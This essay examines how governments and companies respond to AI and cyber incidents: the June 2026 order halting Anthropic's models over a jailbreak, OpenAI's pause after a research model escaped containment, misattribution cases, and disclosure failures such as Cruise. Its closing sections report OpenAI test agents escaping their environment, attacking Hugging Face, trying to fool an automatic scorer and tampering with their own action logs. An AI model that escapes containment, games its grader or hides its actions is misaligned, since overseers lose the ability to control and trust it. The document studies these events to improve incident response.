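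On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

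The technical fix was fairly small. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which is still a minor inconvenience for users.

Even then, the restart came in stages. For the first week, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to reconnect. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones.

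### Was the order a panic response?

The order was certainly drastic, but it is less clear whether officials acted out of fear, skipped checks they could have made, or went further than their evidence justified.

Officials knew that a credible company had found a real way around the safeguards, and that several other companies were worried enough to call. They may also have had the intelligence about China. If that intelligence was solid, it would help explain why the order was based on nationality and why it included Mythos 5. If it was only a suspicion, officials knew little more than what was in Amazon's report.

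The obvious check was to try the same requests on other models. Anthropic had done this by Friday evening, and the Commerce Department has its own testing centre. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, and said the law did not require them to. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter. It is unclear whether anyone at the testing centre examined the jailbreak in that time, and the answer would be the best evidence of whether the order was hasty.

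Undoing the order took two and a half weeks, even though it legally required only a few sentences from Lutnick. The withdrawal did not restore foreign customers' confidence that the models would remain available.

The order's scope is the hardest part to defend. Amazon had found a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also removed Mythos 5, whose approved users had no need to get around those safeguards. It treated a British hospital much like a hostile intelligence service. A narrower response was probably available. Fable 5 already refused many cybersecurity requests, so Anthropic might have been able to block all such requests for a few days while it worked on the flaw, though it is unclear whether either side suggested this. A milder option raises the threshold for drastic action, so officials needed strong evidence that the milder option would fail, and they have not made any public.

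People who talked to reporters described several motives for the order. Sources told Axios that fast-moving technology and clashing personalities had led to "a blunt instrument being hastily deployed". The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. On the public evidence, the order was too broad and may well have been rushed, but nobody has shown that officials were frightened rather than angry or tired of arguing.

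Anthropic's conduct deserves the same scrutiny. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have issued the order if the company had paused access or moved to fix the flaw. Voluntarily pausing Fable 5 over a weekend would have been far less disruptive than what followed, and it could have left Mythos 5 running. But the company, like everyone else, should be judged by what it knew at the time. On Friday afternoon it had a report it considered minor and a threat nobody would explain. It was reasonable to doubt that the flaw was dangerous, but less reasonable to expect that being right about the flaw would be enough to stop the order.

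### OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026

Three months later, OpenAI stopped some of its own work after an incident whose basic facts it reported itself. On 20 September, an internal research model that OpenAI was testing in an environment without internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reports for Fortune that this was the first such case OpenAI had disclosed since it announced tighter controls in August. Those controls followed a two-week pause that OpenAI called after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

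OpenAI was slow to stop the run in which the incident occurred, and at first it stopped only that run. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

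The wider pause covered training, evaluations and the use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. When the company announced it on 25 September, Micah Carroll, one of its safety leads, wrote that "all inference" for those models remained stopped, meaning that nobody was running them. The pause extended well beyond one run, but the company had found a gap in its network restrictions that could have affected other runs too, so the scope fitted the evidence fairly well.

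TechSpot's headline that OpenAI's "kill switch failed" is true only of the automatic stop. The manual stop worked as soon as somebody used it, so this was not a case of operators being unable to stop a model. Oddly, though, nobody used it for two and a half hours after a person had seen the alert. That person might have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, much as the operators at Three Mile Island assumed from an indicator light that a valve had closed. They might also have misjudged how serious the alert was. Either way, the delay seems to have come from people relying on a mechanism that they had not confirmed was working.

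OpenAI decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then carrying out more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It chose not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with changes intended to make the replacement better behaved. On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models.

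OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It did not announce this until 23 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by then the company had tightened security and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that its strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is much faster than the earlier two and a half hours, but it still depends on someone giving the order.

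OpenAI's stop looks better than the government's because OpenAI said what had gone wrong and what it would check before restarting, which gave outsiders at least a rough standard to hold it to. The June letter contained nothing similar. But OpenAI's decision was also easier, because it had confirmed the incident, owned the systems and could read the logs. It was mostly halting research and internal use, so customers probably lost little. A company can also restart too quickly, since each idle day costs it money. OpenAI had already paused once that summer and introduced fixes, but the fixes had not been enough.

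### The case for stopping early and being wrong

All three stops drew criticism, but it would often be a mistake to wait for certainty before stopping.

Agents can do a great deal while people investigate. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If nothing is wrong, halting a test run for an hour loses only an hour of computing, so little evidence is needed to justify a halt, and many sensible halts will turn out to be unnecessary.

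Stopping a model early also tends to do less harm than stopping it late. The order against Fable 5 came three days after its release, when people could still go back to their old tools. After a year, hospitals and banks might have built the model into their daily work, and the same order would have done far more damage. Officials who seriously doubt a new model therefore have a reason to act quickly, even on weaker evidence than they would need later.

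People also have to be willing to use the switch, and fear of a reprimand makes them wait for more proof. If a company wants its staff to stop a dangerous run within minutes, it has to accept some stops that look foolish afterwards.

These arguments support stopping quickly but not stopping everything. Colonial's managers were probably right to act within about an hour, and the regulator complained about how they had planned to shut down and restart. The Commerce Department could have acted just as fast against Fable 5 alone, for a fixed number of days, with a stated condition for lifting the order. That would have given it time to test Amazon's finding, with much less disruption if the finding proved minor. Anthropic might still have objected, but it had said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

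Needless shutdowns also do harm that the person ordering them may never see. According to Herrera and Nolan, some Amazon employees joked afterwards that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Amazon had acted responsibly by reporting a flaw it found in another company's product. If such a report takes the product offline worldwide for two and a half weeks, the next company to find a flaw may hesitate to report it. Officials who want to stop a real danger early would then hear about it later.

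## Retaliation against the wrong party

Unlike a shutdown, retaliation requires a government or company to decide who or what caused the incident. Investigators usually need longer to establish this than leaders want to wait. If the leaders choose wrongly, they harm someone who had nothing to do with the incident, while whoever or whatever caused it carries on.

### Why attribution is slow and responses don't wait

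Investigators often start with the last computer that an intruder's traffic passed through. Its address reveals little, because intruders tend to work through a chain of other people's machines. To go back one step, investigators need that machine's logs, but its owner may live abroad, have deleted the logs or want a court order first. Once investigators reach the computer where the chain starts, they still have to find out who was using it, whether that person worked for a government and what they meant to do.

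It is harder to work out who is responsible for an attack when an AI agent carried it out. Somebody may have told the agent to attack, or it may have gone outside its instructions. The company that built the model, the company running it and the customer who set the task may be in three different countries. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that an AI system could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and that a swarm of autonomous agents might have no clear operator to punish. In July 2026, Hugging Face spent days not knowing who had attacked it before learning that the attackers were another company's test agents.

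Leaders have reasons to act before investigators finish. The attack may still be going on, and a government that does nothing for weeks can look weak. Leaders also tend to have a suspect already, usually a rival they were worried about before the incident.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998 someone was breaking into American military computers. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. According to the National Security Archive, the intruders got into at least 11 systems, and investigators detected intrusions or attempts at bases from Andrews, near Washington, to Okinawa. The systems were unclassified, but they included the logistics and accounting computers that the military relies on to send forces abroad.

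At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf, after Iraq barred United Nations weapons inspectors from several sites. Investigators then found that the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. The route, timing and targets suggested that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment.

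These clues were weak evidence. An Iraqi hacker would have had good reason to use Emirnet, but anyone else who found a way into it could have used it too. The timing meant little without figures on how often people broke into military computers when there was no crisis. Less than a year earlier, the government had run an exercise in which presumed foreign attackers got into defence networks. That exercise may have made it easier to imagine a hostile state behind the break-ins than a teenager.

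Tracing the intruders took about three weeks. Their route also ran through American universities and private internet companies, and investigators needed either consent or a court order to look at the records. Harvard handed over system logs on 13 February, but 11 days later the FBI was still collecting consent from Harvard's users for a full backup. After learning that the intruders had used their computer, one private citizen agreed to stop it from deleting old logs.

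The culprits were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been guiding them. An FBI memo records that agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February, based partly on evidence from a court-ordered wiretap. Both Californians confessed in front of their parents.

The United States did not strike Iraq over the intrusions, so this was at most a near miss. Officials had asked whether Iraq was responsible, but they kept investigating rather than assuming it was. If fighting had broken out in the second week, though, commanders would have had to decide whether the intrusions were part of Iraq's war effort, and their best evidence would have been Emirnet and a coincidence of dates.

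### The Illinois water pump, 2011

The cyberattack reported in Illinois in 2011 never happened, unlike Solar Sunrise, which was a real attack with a mistaken suspect. After a pump burned out at a small public water district near Springfield, the state's terrorism and intelligence centre issued a report on 10 November called "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that someone using an internet address in Russia had broken into the control system and switched it on and off until the pump failed.

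The address was Russian, but the person using it was Jim Mimlitz, an American contractor who worked on the system and had logged in while on holiday. He did so five months before the pump failed (Associated Press, 2011). The investigators assumed somebody had stolen his password, and nobody phoned to ask him. Mimlitz said he could have cleared the matter up quickly.

Instead it took 13 days. ICS-CERT, the federal team responsible for industrial control systems, did not learn of the report until 16 November. According to its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), the team examined a log file, which did not support the claim of an intrusion, and then sent people to the plant to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more records. On 23 November it announced that neither it nor the FBI had found evidence of an intrusion, or of malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia.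 The pump's failure had not affected any customers, and its cause was still unknown.

By then the original report had leaked. Joe Weiss, who ran a control-system security firm, summarised it on his blog and, according to KrebsOnSecurity, criticised federal agencies and the water industry's information-sharing centre for failing to alert others. His criticism would have been fair if the attack had been real, since other water districts might have been next. The Department of Homeland Security was more careful, saying publicly that it had no credible, corroborated data showing a risk to infrastructure or public safety.

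The Associated Press wrote of "a minor panic", but nobody seems to have done anything drastic. The error was to accuse someone before making an easy and obvious check. The investigators had two real facts, a login from Russia and a broken pump, and assumed they were connected. An AI incident could produce many such pairs, because agents leave long logs and some part of a long log will nearly always look odd to someone investigating a failure.

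### The Robot Insurgency exercises

In both cases officials had time to find out they were wrong. RAND, an American research organisation, tested what senior officials might want to do if people were dying and the culprit was unknown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025.

RAND designed each run to last two hours and involve 10 to 16 players, with no preparation. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the senior National Security Council officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. After an expert briefed them on events, the players discussed what to recommend.

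In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. There are reports of similar attacks worldwide, and the government can't work out who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

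In every run, the first turn became an argument about who was responsible, especially whether China was involved. The players said an attack by China would be an act of war, and thought it would call for an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players saw these options as mutually exclusive, since it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help.

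The table sets out this dilemma. The responses are the players' own, and the costs are inferences from the scenario.

| Suspected cause | Response the players favoured | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and mobilise to pre-empt further Chinese moves | China sees an unprovoked mobilisation, and rogue agents spread while the two countries prepare to fight |
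| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it | If China did it, the attacker helps to run the response |
| Rogue AI | Work closely with China to lock down networks | If China did it, the United States shows the attacker its weak points and may leave Taiwan exposed |
| Not yet known | Protect systems and isolate suspect ones, without accusing anyone | Some services stop for no reason, and a guilty state goes unanswered for a while |

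The last row covers "no-regret" actions, the players' term for steps they thought were right whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Acting against the most likely suspect can be a mistake, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the officials have narrowed the possibilities to China and a rogue AI, and count only the harm beyond what the right response would have caused. Mobilising against China does 100 units of harm if the AI was responsible. Cooperating with China does 30 if China was responsible. Taking only the no-regret actions while the investigation continues does 10 in either case. If there is a 60% chance that China was responsible, the expected harm is 40 units from mobilising,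 18 from cooperating and 10 from taking only the no-regret actions. Mobilising is the worst of the three options even though China is the most likely culprit, and it becomes the best only if the probability that China was responsible is above 90%.

The players also feared further attacks, and said that if they were unsure whether more were coming, they would lean towards more aggressive responses and towards prevention, even if the preventive steps were themselves disruptive. The same sums show why this is partly reasonable. Suppose further attacks will add 30 units of harm unless the officials respond to the right culprit. Waiting now causes 40 units, mistaken cooperation 60 and mistaken mobilisation 130, so mobilising becomes the best choice once the officials are about 69% sure that China is responsible, instead of 90%. They would need less evidence against China, although they had learned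 nothing new about who was responsible.

Fear could also lead officials to misjudge when to retaliate. Striking the wrong party does nothing to stop the next attack, so the harm from further attacks counts against a mistaken strike as well as against waiting. Officials who count it only against waiting will set their threshold for retaliating too low.

The urgency of retaliation also depends on its purpose. A government that only wants to punish an attacker can usually wait, since it can still do so a month later. The players' response to China had a deadline because it was meant to preempt a possible move against Taiwan. The players also asked for ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis. Fear of what a rival might do next can thus create an urgency that the cyberattack itself does not.

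### What the players wanted to switch off

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and cut critical infrastructure off from attack, but found they didn't know how. They doubted the government could carry out a mass shutdown, and they didn't know which systems were most at risk. Lacking a better guide, they used the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors as an initial guide to what to unplug.

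They therefore asked for a targeted shutdown, which would turn off particular vulnerable systems instead of all of them. The government would need to know which machines were in use and work with the companies that made and ran them, some of them foreign. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, because an attacker who controlled a robot's software might disable any other kind. In two runs, players also worried about security and civil rights if the government could switch off so many products.

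In the second turn the players looked for ways to attack the agents, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. The AI was the right target by then, but a pulse could also disable uninfected machines, including those in hospitals. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, some thought civilians might be asked to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

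### What four role-plays cannot show

The exercises are good evidence that informed people find the dilemma real and that most of the tools they want to use don't exist, but they are poor evidence of what a government would do, because most of the players were analysts. By RAND's count, there were about 50 players, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials. Eleven of those officials were in the fourth run. The third run had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones.

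RAND also wrote the dilemma into the scenario. Its summary of the first turn has the government considering military options against suspected states, so it isn't surprising that the players discussed them. The researchers deliberately emphasised loss of control and made small changes to the scenario between runs. No group played a version with a known culprit, so the results have no baseline. Smith and colleagues report the themes their notetakers recorded, not how many players favoured each action. The players also faced no real consequences for their decisions.

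The choice between China and a rogue AI also leaves out some cases, such as a Chinese company losing control of its own agents. An attack by those agents would come from China, but treating it as an act of war would be as mistaken as accusing OpenAI's management of ordering the attack on Hugging Face. The players came close to raising this problem when they asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, which is a separate question from who owns the agent.

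The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes another exercise with similar ambiguity, held in April 2025. It began with uncertain intelligence about a possible loss of control at an American AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, along with hints that China might have built human-level AI. One participant said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The account doesn't give the teams' decisions, so it is unclear whether they would have blamed the right party.

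### When a failure could be sabotage

In the RAND scenario, officials must decide who is behind an attack. A proposal for AI deterrence could leave officials unsure whether an attack has happened at all. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which they named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

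The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. The only state to have it might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would sooner sabotage the project than let it succeed. They could quietly degrade a model's training or openly destroy a data centre. Because every state knows this, none would dare to race ahead. MAIM is partly a prediction that states will behave this way and partly a set of proposals for making the standoff safer.

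Sabotage of a training run is hard to identify because runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a careful saboteur would try to imitate an ordinary failure. Suppose a national AI project has 100 serious failures a year, one of them caused by a rival. Investigators have a test that is positive for 80% of sabotage and 5% of ordinary faults. By Bayes' rule, a failure that tests positive has only about a 14% chance of being sabotage. Now suppose states have adopted MAIM and officials believe that rivals cause one failure in ten. After the same test result, they would put the chance of sabotage at 64%. That is sound reasoning if rivals do cause that many failures. But if officials believe it only because the doctrine led them to expect sabotage, they will treat failures that are mostly bugs as attacks, and may retaliate against a state that did nothing. Engineers could also make the opposite mistake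 and spend months debugging a model that someone was sabotaging.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to several critics that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because states would sabotage a threatening project to stop it, not to punish an earlier attack. They argue that the risk of sabotage could deter a project even if no one could identify the saboteur. They also argue that poor information and early strikes are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them through agreed forms of verification, talks about red lines and a ladder of escalating steps.

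The first reply is right that the saboteur may not care whether the victim can name a culprit, but it doesn't address what the victim will do. A government that suspects sabotage may still retaliate, and if it can't identify the saboteur, it may choose the likeliest rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, early sabotage can signal that a rival has crossed a line. But sabotage that passes for a bug sends no signal, and a victim that blames the wrong state will think the signal came from that state. The saboteur could avoid both problems by claiming responsibility, but it would then be admitting to an attack.

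The red lines are also a problem. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI develops gradually, with no moment as unmistakable as a missile launch, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. They also point out that sabotage could provoke a much larger response. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity is useful, and note that nobody has taken down the American power grid even though the threshold for retaliation is unclear. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid.

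*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) applies the distinction between false alarms and misses to rival states. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a push to build superintelligence and sabotage the project. American spies might also watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Arnold worries most about a spiral in which each side decides to strike first because it expects the other to strike on thin evidence. He still regards Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a useful starting point, provided that states can observe each other better.

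Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for checks. If they are right, MAIM's dangers are more manageable than Arnold fears. If a breakthrough took days, a state that saw a suspicious sign would be in much the same position as an officer with an unresolved missile alarm, but with far worse sensors.

Later work at RAND has looked for alternatives to threatening an early strike. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that a game-theoretic model of the AGI race becomes less stable when pre-emptive strikes are possible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues for mutual restraint and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United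 States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. A country that can absorb an attack also loses less by waiting to find out who was behind it. But resilience takes years to build, and a rival might see it as preparation for a race.

### Evidence of restraint

Evidence suggests that governments don't lash out every time someone attacks their computers. In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published survey experiments in which Americans read about attacks on their country. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack that did similar damage.

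Schneider had earlier studied a series of American military wargames, played by officials and other experts. The players were reluctant to launch cyberattacks early in a crisis, partly because they feared escalation, and they seldom responded to a cyberattack with force. Political scientists who have compiled data on cyber operations between rival states likewise find that few led to serious escalation. States have more often responded with sanctions, criminal charges or cyber operations of their own, or not visibly responded.

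These three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Survey respondents do not decide whether to retaliate, and wargame players risk nothing, but the data record what governments did. The data omit retaliation that stayed secret, a limitation the surveys and games do not share. Solar Sunrise also fits the pattern, since officials had a plausible enemy and a military force on its way to the region, but did not strike before they knew who was responsible.

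Slow attribution may help explain the restraint. A government that needs weeks to identify an attacker also has weeks to calm down and consider milder options. If so, faster attribution helps only when it is also accurate. An AI tool that named a culprit within an hour, as confidently as the aids that misled the students and pilots in the automation experiments, could eliminate that delay while the attacker's identity was still uncertain.

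The evidence is weakest for the kind of incident that RAND imagined. Most cyberattacks between states have stolen information or interrupted services, and very few have killed anyone, whereas 26 deaths in one city would put any government under pressure to act. Past attackers also had motives that governments could understand. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader. The game suggests that restraint towards ordinary hacking might not extend to an AI project that officials believed could end their country's independence, although its players were not mistaken about who was ahead and faced no real consequences for going to war.

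On this evidence, war is an unlikely result of an ordinary AI incident with an unknown cause. Smaller errors, such as a mistaken public accusation or sanctions against the wrong firm, are much more likely because they need less proof and officials consider them safe. They still carry some risk, since the Illinois centre accused a nonexistent intruder on the basis of one unchecked report, and an accused government has to decide whether the accusation is an honest mistake or a pretext.

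## Withholding information

Governments and companies are more likely to blame the wrong party when the people who know most about an incident say nothing. Those people keep quiet for various reasons, which are sometimes decent.

### Why people keep quiet

Disaster researchers have written most about elite panic, which is usually a poor reason for secrecy because the public seldom panics. An AI developer might still worry that customers will abandon a product over a fault that engineers can fix in a day.

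Companies also worry about liability, which is a more ordinary reason to withhold information. If a company describes its own mistake, people who sue it can use that description, so its lawyers will usually want it to say little until they are sure of the facts.

A developer may also withhold information because a full account of how an agent escaped from a test may show competitors how the developer trains its models. If investors are watching, managers may hope to fix the problem before it affects the share price.

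National security can be a stronger reason for withholding information. A government may know who attacked a system only because it has a spy, and it would lose the spy by naming the attacker. But the people it doesn't tell have to act without the evidence, as Anthropic did in June when the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models without explaining why.

Often a company says little because nobody yet knows what happened, not because it is hiding something. Early accounts of an incident are frequently wrong, and a company that publishes one may have to retract it.

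A company's reasons for withholding information last for different lengths of time. Uncertainty ends when the investigators finish, and the case for hiding a software flaw weakens once people have had time to fix it. Fear of a lawsuit can last for years. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can ask what it is waiting for and when it will next report.

### What silence does to everyone else

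If an AI agent has stolen passwords for an outside service, the staff there need to know about the theft before they can change the passwords and look for intruders. Until then, the agent may still have access. Users also need to know about a fault found in a model or a car, because every copy may have it and they can't check for a problem they haven't heard of.

People also have to make decisions while they wait, so they use whatever explanation is available, including a rumour, and treat the silence itself as evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks that 20% of companies are hiding something serious. Companies that are hiding something stay silent 90% of the time, and honest ones stay silent 45% of the time because they are still investigating. By Bayes' rule, silence raises the regulator's suspicion from 20% to 33%. If all but 10% of honest companies put out a short statement within a day,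 silence raises it to 69%. An honest company that stays silent on its lawyers' advice can therefore look guilty because others in its industry speak sooner.

The suspicion grows if someone else reveals the missing facts. The regulator then has reason to doubt the company's earlier statements too, and may demand documents where it would previously have accepted a phone call.

### Cruise, October 2023

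At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, hit her too. Cruise later said that the taxi had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out how the company had dealt with regulators after the incident. The firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents for its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

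Uncertainty explains most of what Cruise left out in the first few hours. A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths behind the car, but his photographs did not reach the company's database until about 2:20 a.m. A 45-second video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's systems did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m. Until then, staff worked from a 14-second clip that ended too early to show the dragging.

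The first news stories said that the Cruise car had caused the accident and did not mention the Nissan. As many as 200 employees got an emergency page and joined an online "war room", where they soon worked almost entirely on correcting that story. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee told the lawyers that staff had "aborted" it because it took too much manual work.

By the morning of 3 October, Cruise's leaders had discussed the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials that day. Uncertainty could therefore no longer explain any failure to mention it. The leaders planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. What each audience learned varied a good deal.

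| Audience | What Cruise showed or sent | Did Cruise point out the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman | No |
| NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency | The full video over a poor connection, then a copy within hours | No |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: the full video over a poor connection, or only part of it | No |
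| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | The full video, with no connection trouble | Yes, according to Cruise's staff |

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. It accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again after the impact, and said it had learned of this from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but a forensic check could not establish which version the DMV saw. Both sides may be describing the meeting honestly. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) cites two people familiar with the video who said the dragging was easy to miss, and a bad connection would have made it harder to see.

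Cruise's treatment of journalists is harder to excuse. It kept giving them incomplete facts and video after it had the full recording. A company spokesman wrote in an internal message, "We have no obligation to share anything with the press." That may have been legally true, but Cruise had chosen to share the part that put the blame on another driver.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not list the share price as a cause, although GM was about to report its earnings. It found that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it did not interview any regulators.

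That last finding looks weaker after the federal penalties of 2024. In September, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's first written reports had left out the dragging. In November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. But NHTSA had received the full video on the first day, and Cruise probably wouldn't have sent it if it had a settled plan to hide the dragging. It seems more likely that Cruise reported the facts that suited it and hoped others would notice the rest.

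### What the crash cost and what the silence cost

The woman was injured when the Nissan hit her and the Cruise car then hit and dragged her, and no later disclosure could have changed those injuries. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. It would also have had to fix its software no matter how open it had been, and in November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

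The two federal penalties are the clearest cost of the disclosure failure, but they totaled $2 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of GM. The suspension was far more damaging, but the DMV said both that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that its cars were not safe. Cruise might therefore have lost its permit even if it had been candid, though perhaps for a shorter time. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the suspension was a "direct result" of how Cruise's staff behaved, which gives too little weight to the DMV's finding that the cars were unsafe.

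Cruise cut staff, and its senior management changed. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition, so the badly explained video was probably not the only reason the company failed.

The silence may also have put other people at risk. Other Cruise cars had the same fault and stayed on California's roads for the 22 days between the crash and the suspension. Luckily, no second pedestrian was dragged. NHTSA could have spotted the fault in its copy of the video, but the DMV could take the cars off the road, and if its account is right, Cruise had not told it about the fault.

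Publishing the full Quinn Emanuel report did not settle the public argument either. Dan Luu compared the report with five news stories about it and suspected that the writers of four of them had not read it.

### The pressure on OpenAI, July and August 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an unknown autonomous agent had attacked it. The announcement was useful even though it did not name a culprit. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own test agents were responsible, soon after finding this out.

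OpenAI's first account was short, and people outside the company wanted much more detail. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said the company should share far more so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge knew what the agents under it were doing. The answers mattered to other developers because their own agents might behave the same way.

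OpenAI replied that it was still investigating, with outside advisers and a board committee overseeing the work, and would publish a technical report after the review. It gave no date. The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the company accepted responsibility. Hugging Face had published its own technical timeline on 29 July, less than two weeks after its first announcement.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Hugging Face had to reconstruct an attack on its own systems, while OpenAI had to work out what a large number of agents had been doing since May. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. OpenAI had described that board at a security conference on 5 August, so it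 was not silent for the whole period. Five weeks is a reasonable time for such a review, but the company could have published findings as it confirmed them and said when the rest would follow.

In the meantime, many news reports wrongly said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood, working from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting answers they had not earned properly. The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A developer who believed the news reports might have locked up its answer keys and left its logs unprotected.

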